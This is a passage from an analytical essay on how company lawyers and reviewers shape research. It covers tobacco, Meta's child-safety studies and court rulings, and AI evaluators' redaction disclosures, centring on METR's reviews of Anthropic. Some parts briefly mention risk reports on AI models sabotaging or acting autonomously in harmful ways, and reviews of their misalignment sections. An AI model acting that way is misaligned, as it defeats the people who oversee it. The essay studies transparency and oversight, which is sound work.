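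Brown and Williamson belonged to British American Tobacco, whose scientists studied the effects of smoking. The American company's lawyers worried that smokers who sued it would obtain the scientists' reports. In 1979 J. Kendrick Wells, one of the lawyers, proposed that the legal department control the incoming reports to give the company the best argument for privilege, while research staff kept access to them. In a 1985 memo he described marking biological studies as "deadwood". The company would remove these from its files and consider shipping them to Britain. He suggested that staff make no notes or lists of what they removed. The memo does not show whether anyone shipped the documents.

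Lawyers also chose some of the outside scientists the industry paid. The Council for Tobacco Research, an industry body, told the public that it funded independent science. A board of scientists selected most of its grants, but lawyers selected its "special projects", some of which were meant to support the companies' defence in court or to find scientists who might testify for them.

In 1983 Philip Morris, another cigarette maker, made its researchers Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele withdraw a paper that a journal had accepted. They had found that rats would press a lever to receive nicotine, which suggested that it was addictive. The company closed their laboratory the following year. DeNoble told Congress in 1994 that the company had not wanted to generate results that could hurt it in lawsuits.

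The Brown and Williamson papers were only a selection, secretly copied by a paralegal, and may have made the lawyers' conduct look more typical than it was. Courts later saw far more evidence. In 1998 a Minnesota judge relied on the crime-fraud exception to order tobacco companies to hand over about 39,000 documents that they had claimed were privileged. In 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major companies had deceived the public for decades. She found that their lawyers had told scientists what to study, vetted research papers, and used baseless claims of privilege to hide documents.

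### Meta's research on children in virtual reality

In September 2025 six current and former Meta employees accused the company of suppressing research on children who used its virtual reality products. Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple company whistleblowers expose Meta for repeatedly covering up dangers to kids* (2025), a statement by the group representing them, alleges that Meta repeatedly deleted or doctored evidence of grooming, sexual harassment and violence. According to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), the six said Meta had used lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive studies since Congress began scrutinising it in 2021. They said the lawyers wanted to establish "plausible deniability".

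Jason Sattizahn, one of the six, told a Senate subcommittee that Meta had manipulated research to cover up dangers to users (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). In a letter released by Senator Blackburn's office, senators cited guidance that researchers should not ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. If Meta followed that guidance, the survey could not have produced unwelcome findings on either subject that would need editing.

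*The Washington Post*, which first reported the claims, described an interview in which a teenage boy in Germany told Meta's researchers that adults in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under 10. Two researchers said their boss then ordered the deletion of the recording and all written records of the teenager's remarks. Meta responded that privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The boy interviewed was a teenager, so it is debatable whether those rules applied.

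Meta rejected the broader accusation as a false narrative built from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. If so, Meta did not stop such research altogether, but the number of approvals does not refute the claim that lawyers restricted what researchers could ask or report.

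### Four documents and three courts

The October 2025 ruling concerned different research, on teenagers who used Facebook and Instagram. The District of Columbia had sued Meta under its consumer protection law, and Meta wanted to take back four documents it had handed over. The documents contained messages from November 2022 to July 2023 in which researchers repeated or discussed lawyers' advice. Meta was already facing related lawsuits in federal court during that period.

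Judge Williams let the District keep the four documents under the crime-fraud exception. In January 2026, a federal court in California refused to apply the exception to the same documents (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes the federal court's reasoning at length. Much of that reasoning concerned MYST, a study of young users.

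| Subject of the messages | D.C. Superior Court | Federal court in California |
|---|---|---|
| Wording about teenagers' vulnerability (two documents) | Lawyers advised removing it because government investigators could use it | Staff discussed changing the study proposal but in the end kept the wording |
| Research on harm to teenagers' mental health | Lawyers tried to block or redesign it because of the lawsuits | Lawyers discussed redesigning the study, and earlier versions survive |
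| Slides for executives on harmful content | The messages recount legal advice about the presentation | Lawyers suggested changes to the slides, and earlier versions survive |

Williams noted that lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research. She concluded that there was probable cause to believe that Meta had used this advice to obscure its liability, but expressly left open whether it had. She rejected the District's other arguments, including that Meta had given up the privilege when Nick Clegg publicly denied that it buried unwelcome research. Meta called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. It also said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing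 teen harm, judge rules*.

The federal court found that no evidence had been lost, mainly because Meta still had the text from before and after the advice, and ordered Meta to produce both versions. The plaintiffs could raise the issue again if the earlier versions turned out not to exist. They tried again over the slides, but in May Magistrate Judge Peter Kang ordered Meta to produce the original slides and kept the messages about them secret, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

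This reasoning protects the plaintiffs better than it protects other readers. Lawyers can compare two versions of a presentation years later, but executives who saw only the edited slides made decisions about teenagers' safety without knowing what was missing.

A state court in Los Angeles also refused to apply the exception. It held that legal advice on how to direct research, how to describe findings and whether to publish them is privileged, provided the company does not destroy the evidence or conceal it in litigation. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta's challenge to Williams's decision, quotes the ruling. In July 2026 the District's appeals court rejected that challenge because Meta had not shown a "clear and indisputable" error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). That test is much harder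 to meet than the one in an ordinary appeal, so the rejection does not establish that Williams was right.

The federal trial brought by several states opened in Oakland the following month, and Meta tried to keep Jason Sattizahn from testifying about its lawyers. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude that testimony entirely. She considered a lawyer's comments on ongoing research to be business advice and not privileged, though she did protect one document that contained only a legal opinion. According to the Daily Journal, she gave the example of a lawyer changing report "A" into "A1". The researcher could normally still testify about what was in A, even if the lawyer's instructions were privileged. She also questioned whether Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about social media.

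Her view of research advice is very different from the Los Angeles court's. This is partly because federal courts in that region consider the main purpose of each communication, whereas California's state courts look first at the relationship between the people communicating. A company with lawsuits in several courts therefore cannot be sure that its lawyers' comments on research will stay secret.

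On 26 August Meta agreed to settle with 47 states and the District of Columbia for up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The agreement, which still needed court approval, ended the Oakland trial before the jury reached a verdict. As a result, no court may ever decide whether Meta's lawyers took part in a fraud.

### Would companies study less?

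The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in its brief that lawyers must be able to warn staff about careless wording. An employee who writes "this is negligence" in a note is stating a legal conclusion, and an opponent could present that employee's guess as the company's view. If a court can treat such a warning as an attempt to obscure liability, much ordinary legal advice could lose its protection and employees might stop asking for it.

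That criticism of Williams's broad language is fair, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the advice she described, because deleting evidence of what a company knows about teenagers is different from correcting a legal term. Employees can still get candid legal advice if privilege covers their questions to lawyers without giving lawyers control over the findings.

Companies can also argue that they will do less research if opponents can use it against them. The states' case against Meta relied heavily on Meta's internal research and communications, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury in a separate case found that Meta and YouTube knew their platforms could harm minors but failed to warn users adequately, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. A company that had never studied its young users would have given the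 plaintiffs less evidence of what it knew.

The whistleblowers' account partly supports this argument. They said Meta tightened its control of research after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies in 2021. But no one appears to have measured how much research companies have abandoned for fear of lawsuits. A company that avoids research also takes a legal risk, since American courts can hold a manufacturer responsible for dangers it should have discovered.

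Stronger privilege would do little to remove the incentive, because the facts that researchers discover are not privileged, even if every message to a lawyer is. Lawmakers would have to create a new rule to protect those facts, which could keep more findings from the public. Under a compromise that Congress tried in 2005, hospitals can confidentially send reports of medical errors to specialist safety organisations, but patients' original medical records remain available to courts. A similar law for AI could protect a company's discussion of a chatbot's failures without hiding the test results.

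Another approach is to let outsiders do the research. Meta says the settlement will establish an independent research foundation and that the company will give it data from users who consent, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. The foundation's researchers could study teenagers without asking Meta's lawyers which questions were legally safe, though they would still depend on Meta for data.

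### What applies to AI research

These cases are about cigarettes, social media and virtual reality. They don't show that lawyers at AI companies have hidden dangerous findings, and no court appears to have ruled on lawyers' edits to AI research. A privilege dispute in a lawsuit over Meta's AI training came fairly close, although it was not about reviewing research. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) rejected the crime-fraud exception for one document because the plaintiffs had not shown that the alleged crime was still under way when the document was created.

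AI companies are subject to the same law of privilege and have similar reasons to worry about their own findings. Authors have sued them over copyright, and families have sued them over suicides they blame on chatbots. A study of how a model responds to suicidal users could help either side in such a case. Nicholas Carlini's complaint about Google's lawyers is the closest documented example from AI research, but it concerned one paper, not the decades of deception that Kessler found.

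Another difference is that researchers still disagree about many of the harms of AI, whereas the evidence that smoking caused cancer was overwhelming by the time Wells wrote his 1985 memo. A lawyer who questions a strong claim about a chatbot is therefore more likely to have a point. Outsiders can also check many findings about released models, but they can't check studies of users' private conversations, which are the AI research most like Meta's studies of teenagers.

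### Limits on the lawyers' role

Lawyers should not commission or design studies in a company's research programme. They can tell researchers how to recruit children lawfully and which data require consent, but scientists should choose the questions. A lawyer could insist on parental consent for a survey about body image, but should not remove a question because the answers might help a plaintiff. A company facing a lawsuit may need its lawyers to commission tests for its defence. It should keep these tests separate from the research programme, and should not move an existing study into the legal department to claim privilege.

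Researchers should keep legal advice separate from data and drafts. If a lawyer writes comments directly into a results file, a court may have to go through it line by line to decide what is privileged. If she puts the advice in a separate memo, researchers can keep using the results, and the company can publish them or hand them over, without revealing confidential advice.

No one should delete a finding from the internal record because it could increase the company's liability, even if there is a good reason to leave it out of the published paper. This rule can protect the company too, since the federal court in California accepted Meta's claim of privilege mainly because of the surviving drafts. Privacy law may require researchers to destroy a recording, but they can usually keep the finding without the personal details. In the German case, Meta could have kept an anonymous note that a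 participant had reported adults propositioning a child under 10.

This rule does not help if staff never write the finding down. Wells suggested that employees make no notes of the files they removed, and a lawyer today could give the same advice by phone. A company can make this harder by requiring researchers to register each study before it begins and to record why any study was stopped or redesigned.

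## Recording changes and telling readers about them

A register of studies shows which projects a company stopped, but not how the wording of a finished draft changed. For that, a company needs a change record, which lists every change reviewers requested and how the authors responded. Outsiders usually cannot read the whole record, because it contains the secrets the company removed from the paper. The company can still publish a shorter statement that describes what kind of material is missing and whether the findings depend on it.

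No AI company appears to publish its change records or its rules for keeping them. Public statements about changes are easier to find, and the most detailed ones come from the evaluator METR, which also reviews companies' safety reports.

### What a change record contains

Each entry needs the original text, the change the reviewer wanted, the reviewer's name, the ground for the request, the author's reply and the outcome. An entry might look like this:

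| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Paper | "Name bias in a résumé screener", draft of 4 March |
| Original text | "For [client's name, in restricted file 12], the screener ranked the woman lower in 61 of 100 pairs of otherwise identical résumés." |
| Requested change | Delete the sentence |
| Requester | A. Novak, legal department |
| Ground | Clause 9 of the client's contract, which forbids the company to name the client |
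| Author's reply | The clause covers the name but not the result. I suggest "For one corporate client". |
| Outcome | Novak accepted the author's wording on 6 March |

Comparing the two drafts would show only that a client's name was removed. The entry also shows that the lawyer first wanted to delete the result, which the contract did not require. The record should therefore include requests that authors refused or reviewers withdrew. If a product manager asks for a milder conclusion in ten papers and all ten authors refuse, the published papers stay the same, but the head of research would want to know about the requests.

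Reviewers who don't want a record of their requests can make them by phone. A company can discourage this with a rule that authors may ignore any unrecorded request, though the rule will work less well when the caller also decides the author's pay. An author who gets such a call can record the request and ask the caller to confirm it.

The authors, the paper's reviewers, the scientist who compares the drafts and anyone who hears an appeal should be able to read the entries. Most other staff should not, because a complete record would collect the most sensitive sentences from many papers in one place. The company can keep those sentences in a restricted file and refer to them by number, as in the invented entry. If the problem is a stranger's phone number, the record should contain only a masked version, because keeping the full number could breach privacy law.

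Company lawyers may object that an opponent could obtain the record in a lawsuit. They can reduce this risk by entering only the rule and the passage, and giving their legal reasoning in a separate memo. Courts ruled differently on the lawyers' advice to Meta's researchers, so it is uncertain whether a court would treat the entry itself as privileged. An entry that cites a contract clause would do the company little harm in court. Lawyers have good reason not to request a deletion because "plaintiffs could use this", since an entry recording that request might do the company a lot of harm.

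No general law specifies how long a company must keep these records. California requires developers to keep the text they redact from certain safety documents for five years, so five years is a reasonable minimum. A company that is being sued or expects to be has to keep relevant records for longer. Researchers often cite papers for more than five years, and text takes up very little storage, so a company could easily keep most entries for as long as the paper is available.

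### What to tell readers

Readers need to know whether the company reviewed a paper and what powers the reviewers had. If the reviewers had material removed, the authors should also say what kind it was, why it was removed, and whether any conclusion depends on it. For the invented paper, three sentences would be enough: "Our employer's lawyers reviewed this paper. At their request we withheld one client's name. No result changed."

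The statement should cover rewording as well as removal. "The company made no redactions" could be true of a paper in which lawyers had replaced every "danger" with "risk".

METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, an OpenAI model, contained a note on independence. METR explained in it that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. This is unusually frank, since company researchers rarely tell readers that press staff had a say in their papers. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, gave more detail in a comment on the discussion forum LessWrong. He listed three cuts:

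- details and specific wording from the "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm;
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem;
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August.

According to Sato, none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also considered this kind of review reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight. The missing reasoning extracts may matter most to other researchers, because someone who suspects METR misread a passage would want to see the surrounding text. Sato's list reveals no secrets, so METR could probably have put it in the report, where more readers would have found it.

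A year later, METR gave this information at the top of a review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text. Anthropic made no redactions. METR made minor changes to the wording and methodology after Anthropic's feedback but did not change its conclusions.

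Disclosing a veto is useful even when nobody uses it, because an author who knows about the veto may write more cautiously. But readers still have to accept METR's judgement that the changes were minor. Because Anthropic had redacted nothing, METR could presumably have published the original and revised sentences without revealing anything confidential.

METR (2026) came closer to this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The report had two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR published a review of each, with an appendix explaining how the two reviews differed, and readers could compare the texts themselves.

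OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, an evaluator that began working inside the company in November 2026, covers another useful disclosure. According to Apollo's summary of the terms, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may explain how redactions affect both its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. These effects can differ greatly, because an evaluator who has seen all the evidence may be just as confident after the company removes most of it from the report, while readers have much less reason to be.

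### An outside opinion on the redactions

An evaluator can also judge whether the company's redactions were reasonable. Anthropic asked METR to do this in 2025 for a pilot report on sabotage risk. In it, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to act autonomously in harmful ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the full text and the version it planned to publish.

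In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR described the general nature and scope of the redactions and considered whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. It also weighed the company's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency, and asked whether any redaction was material to its own disagreements with the report.

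Anthropic removed fairly little and marked each redaction where it occurred. The missing details concerned how the company filtered its training data and trained its models, how its model generations differed, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic said it made the redactions to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that these reasons covered the redactions, and thought that publishing the details would have done little for transparency or safety, or even done some harm.

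METR's questions also improved the public text. Part of Anthropic's argument depended on the claim that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, but the evidence for this was redacted. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the evidence. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computation used in training with improvements in method. The public report still did not include the estimate itself.

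A footnote in METR's review shows why a fuller change record would help. An earlier version listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR explains that Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, and that some of the remaining issues were new. If so, the review worked as it should. However, readers cannot see which criticisms were removed, or check that Anthropic fixed each problem rather than just persuading METR to drop the criticism.

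#### Evidence that never entered the text

A company can avoid redacting evidence by leaving it out of a document from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. Yet Anthropic's argument relied heavily on non-public evidence, including its own research tests and a survey of how staff used its models. Anthropic summarised the results but did not publish the underlying material. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

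A statement about redactions alone would therefore have missed most of what readers could not see. It is better to ask whether the conclusions depend on any information that the company cut or never included. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, partly answers this question. It states that, except where noted, no company redacted additional information that was important to METR's conclusions.

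### The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development (R&D). If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous capabilities could appear with little warning. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks.

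Anthropic gave METR a great deal of information, including test scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The same blogger, thezvi, quotes METR's list of this information in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Two Anthropic researchers met METR often and spent substantial time collecting data for it. In a few cases Anthropic refused to share relevant information that it considered too sensitive. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR did not try out the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

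METR then sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR was able to publish its main conclusions freely, but wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

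METR included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not publish key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods rather than increases in computing power), or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table had limits because METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove.

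#### What readers could and could not judge

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the public evidence comes from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

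That interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Under other assumptions, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. A reader with only the published analysis could reasonably believe that progress had barely accelerated or that its pace had nearly tripled.

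METR's judgement that the rate had roughly doubled also drew on the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Even with that evidence, METR was not very certain, and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Readers may therefore have lost less on this question than the redaction statement suggests.

Readers lost more on whether progress would continue to accelerate, because Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. METR saw no evidence of significant limits from algorithms, computing power or data in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers cannot tell what information changed METR's understanding, or whether it would have changed their own.

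Readers could not see the estimates of algorithmic progress, but they could see some much weaker evidence. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave this very little weight because staff had answered with little effort and individual speed is not the same as the company's rate of progress.

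#### Anthropic's defence

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its main safety policy, defended the redactions on the day METR published, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions and that many of them matched his. "We redacted a lot", he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an exact account of what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

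He called this a trade-off and said Anthropic was still assessing it. He also said the company would publish its own analysis of its progress in the coming weeks.

The argument is strong for training methods. If Anthropic has found a technique that makes training much more efficient, a competitor could copy it from a good description, and readers do not need that description to judge how fast the company is progressing. The argument is weaker for rates and totals. If Anthropic disclosed that its training methods had improved by a certain factor in a year, competitors would learn that large gains were possible, but not how to achieve them. McCandlish might reply that even this would help competitors, because they could stop exploring approaches that yield less.

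Both of McCandlish's reasons support the same redactions, so readers cannot tell how much Anthropic would have removed for safety alone. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Securities lawyers might well have objected to forecasts about future models, but he did not give this as a reason.

METR endorsed Anthropic's redactions in 2025 but not in 2026. Brinsa points out that in 2026 METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without agreeing with it, and said the public would have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". The two cases differ in whose report was redacted as well as in how much text is missing. In 2025 Anthropic redacted its own report and METR commented on the redactions, whereas in 2026 Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report. Thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions in 2026 but thought the report was worth having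 if they were necessary to get it.

### The public and private risk reports

On the same day, METR published a second document, which compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The report described the dangers Anthropic saw in its models and its safeguards against them, as of 15 July. The private version contained more detail.

In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa quotes it. The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative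 than "less than two".

According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then.

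Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, which was just below two, but left out the company's doubt. Someone who reads "not yet" will assume that the company is fairly sure, and the private version shows that it was not. Omitting the doubt makes the claim stronger, so it has the effect of a substantive edit. The omission is also hard to justify as protecting a secret, because a competitor would learn almost nothing about training models from Anthropic's admission that it might have passed a factor of two.

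Without a change record, readers can't tell whether the difference arose because someone cut the sentence during review or because staff wrote the public version separately and simplified it.

A public figure can also be out of date because it uses older data, even if nobody deleted anything. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. A company that publishes such an estimate should give the date of the newest model included and tell readers if more recent internal results contradict it.

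### California's rule on redactions

California law now requires part of this practice. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish certain safety information when they release a new model. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks.

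Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the redacted information for five years.

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, and removes the most effective instructions from its summary. It could comply by writing that it removed attack instructions to protect public safety, but a black bar without an explanation would not be enough. Because the developer must also keep the full text, an investigator could later compare it with the published version.

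The rule does not cover most documents company researchers write. A paper on bias in a résumé screener is not one of the safety documents the Act requires, and neither is a report that an outside evaluator publishes under its own name. METR disclosed Anthropic's redactions in November because its agreement with the company allowed it to.

The Act also deals with redaction, so a developer that rewrites a sentence instead may not have to describe the change. A separate provision forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. The statement "Not yet by a factor of 2" would probably be hard to challenge under this provision, because it agreed with Anthropic's central estimate. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The Act gives readers no right to see the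 full text, even after five years.

### What readers still cannot check

A redaction statement tells readers that material has been removed, but they still cannot check the conclusions that depend on it. They have to decide how far to trust the person who saw the full evidence.

METR's disclosures, described in Bot Mutiny's account, gave readers some help with that decision. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly to analyse data. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also disclosed that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

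Even a reader who trusts METR completely may find it hard to rely on its interpretation of the redacted evidence, because honest experts could disagree about it. METR wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. Members of METR's team also disagreed among themselves. If Anthropic had removed a simple measurement, METR's word might be enough, but ambiguous data is harder to take on trust, especially when the question is whether AI development is about to speed up further.

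A second group with full access could test METR's interpretation without making the evidence public. Thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggests that Congress ask for METR's full report. Another evaluator could do the same work under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's own analysis may contain new figures, but it would not be an independent check, and the company could omit the same evidence.

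Some of the missing evidence could also become public later. Details of a training method may be worth a lot to competitors in November 2026 and very little two years later, when most developers have moved on. A company could promise to review its redactions on a fixed date and publish whatever is no longer sensitive. Readers would get the evidence too late to act on it, but they could check whether the evaluator had interpreted it correctly and decide how much to trust the evaluator's next report.

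## Deadlines, appeals and the author's right to overrule a reviewer

A company that keeps a change record must still settle who prevails when an author refuses a reviewer's request. No AI company appears to give its researchers a written right to publish over an objection, so presumably a manager or executive decides. A company could give authors more power, from a right to know the reason for an objection to a right to ignore it. American government agencies have tried some of these rights with their own scientists.

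### Publication rules at two American agencies

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) forecasts the weather and helps manage sea fisheries, so its scientists sometimes publish findings that are awkward for its policies. NOAA (2016) requires them to submit a research paper for internal review before sending it to a journal, and limits what the reviewers may do with it.

Reviewers have 30 calendar days. If a paper is too long or complex for that, the official in charge must explain the delay to the author in writing within 10 days and estimate how long the review will take. The official can approve or disapprove the paper but cannot alter it without the author's consent. The decision may depend only on scientific merit, which covers the methods, the impartial presentation of results, and conflicts of interest. An official may not reject a paper because of what it implies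 for the agency's policy or budget. A company could similarly bar its reviewers from rejecting a paper because of what it implies for the company's products or revenue.

When readers might mistake an author's conclusions for NOAA's, the author adds a disclaimer that the conclusions "do not necessarily reflect the views of NOAA or the Department of Commerce", NOAA's parent department. The paper still has to go through review, but the disclaimer lets NOAA release it without appearing to agree with it. Scientists can also write as private citizens. They must give notice if the subject falls within NOAA's work, and NOAA can check for confidential information and breaches of ethics rules, but it cannot forbid publication.

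The framework forbids officials to use review as a basis for prohibiting publication, yet it lets them disapprove papers and leaves each NOAA office to write its own procedure for the resulting disputes. NOAA (2024), a later policy on scientific integrity, promised guidance on differences of scientific opinion but contained none. An author who suspects deliberate interference can file a misconduct complaint under NOAA's *Procedural Handbook for NAO 202-735D.2* (2021), but that is a disproportionate way to settle a dispute over wording. An author whose review runs late can also complain, but cannot treat a missed deadline as approval.

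The rules protect only what NOAA calls a "fundamental research communication". A paper that also deals with policy, budget or management may count as an "official" communication, which needs full clearance, according to NOAA's *SIC FAQs*. An official who wants more control over a paper therefore has a reason to classify it as official. NOAA made this harder by extending the research category to social science, so an economist's study of a fishing quota programme still qualifies as research.

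The US Geological Survey (USGS) also requires approval for its scientific work, whether it appears in the agency's own reports or in outside journals, and tracks each review in an official database. *Levels of Delegated Bureau Approval Authority for U.S. Geological Survey Information Products* (2025) requires bureau-level approval for journal articles and preprints. USGS's *Fundamental Science Practices (FSP) Guidance on Disclaimer Statements* (2019) prohibits disclaimers suggesting that the work falls short of the agency's scientific standards, so adding a disclaimer cannot resolve a dispute over a paper's quality.

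### What the "Gold Standard Science" order changed

President Trump signed the executive order "Restoring Gold Standard Science" on 23 May 2025. It revoked the Biden administration's scientific integrity policies and required agencies to return to those in effect on 19 January 2021, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025). The order overrides any older policy that conflicts with it, as the law firm Carlton Fields explains.

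NOAA issued a policy on January 19, 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term. By September 2026 NOAA again listed that policy as current, although in June another NOAA page had still listed the 2024 version.

The rules themselves changed fairly little for an author with a paper under review. NOAA still lists the 2016 framework, so the 30-day limit and the ban on altering a paper without consent appear to survive. NOAA's *Scientific Integrity* (2021) forbids anyone to ask scientists to suppress or alter findings, and treats deliberately delaying publication without "a clear and compelling reason" as suppression. However, it lacks the 2024 policy's definition of "inappropriate influence", which gave as one example insisting on clearing a scientific product in advance for any purpose except giving notice or checking its technical merit. An author could have cited that example against a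 press officer holding up a paper.

Enforcement changed more, because the order moves oversight from a senior career employee, as the 2024 policy required, to a "senior appointee". The White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* defines this as someone the President appointed or a non-career member of the senior executive service. A scientist who believes that political staff blocked a paper may now have to complain to a political appointee. Both NOAA policies also exempt interference that an executive order explicitly requires, so a president could authorise such interference by issuing one.

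A company's publication policy is easy to change, because an executive can rewrite it without signing anything in public. Researchers would be better protected if the company put their publication rights in the employment contract, which it normally cannot change without their agreement.

### Ways to give authors more power

The options below run from weakest to strongest.

| Option | Who decides if the dispute continues | Who mainly bears the legal risk |
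|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | The reviewer or a manager | The company |
| Appeal to a senior scientist | A scientist without product duties | The company |
| Independent panel | A majority of its members | The company |
| Silence counts as approval | Nobody, if reviewers miss the deadline | The company |
| Publication with a disclaimer | The author | The company |
| Publication without the company's name | The author | The author, if the company treats the paper as private work |
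| Full override | The author | The company, unless the author breaks the stated limits |

Someone who sues over a paper can usually name both the author and the employer as defendants, so the author will want to know who pays. California law generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur doing their jobs. But a company could argue that publishing a paper it had rejected was not part of the job. Its policy should state in advance whether it will cover the author in that case.

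#### Reasons and appeals

Giving written reasons takes a company very little effort. Timnit Gebru asked Google for not much more than this before she lost her job. A reviewer can get around a requirement to give reasons by offering one that nobody could answer, such as "business sensitivity". The author therefore needs to be able to reject any reason that does not specify a passage and the problem with it.

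An appeal to a senior scientist takes the decision away from the people who made the objection. The scientist should understand the research and should not be responsible for a product that the paper might harm. They could settle many disputes within a week. But executives still set the scientist's pay and could give the role to somebody more agreeable after a ruling they disliked. A fixed term of three years would help, and so would publishing how many appeals were made and how many the authors won.

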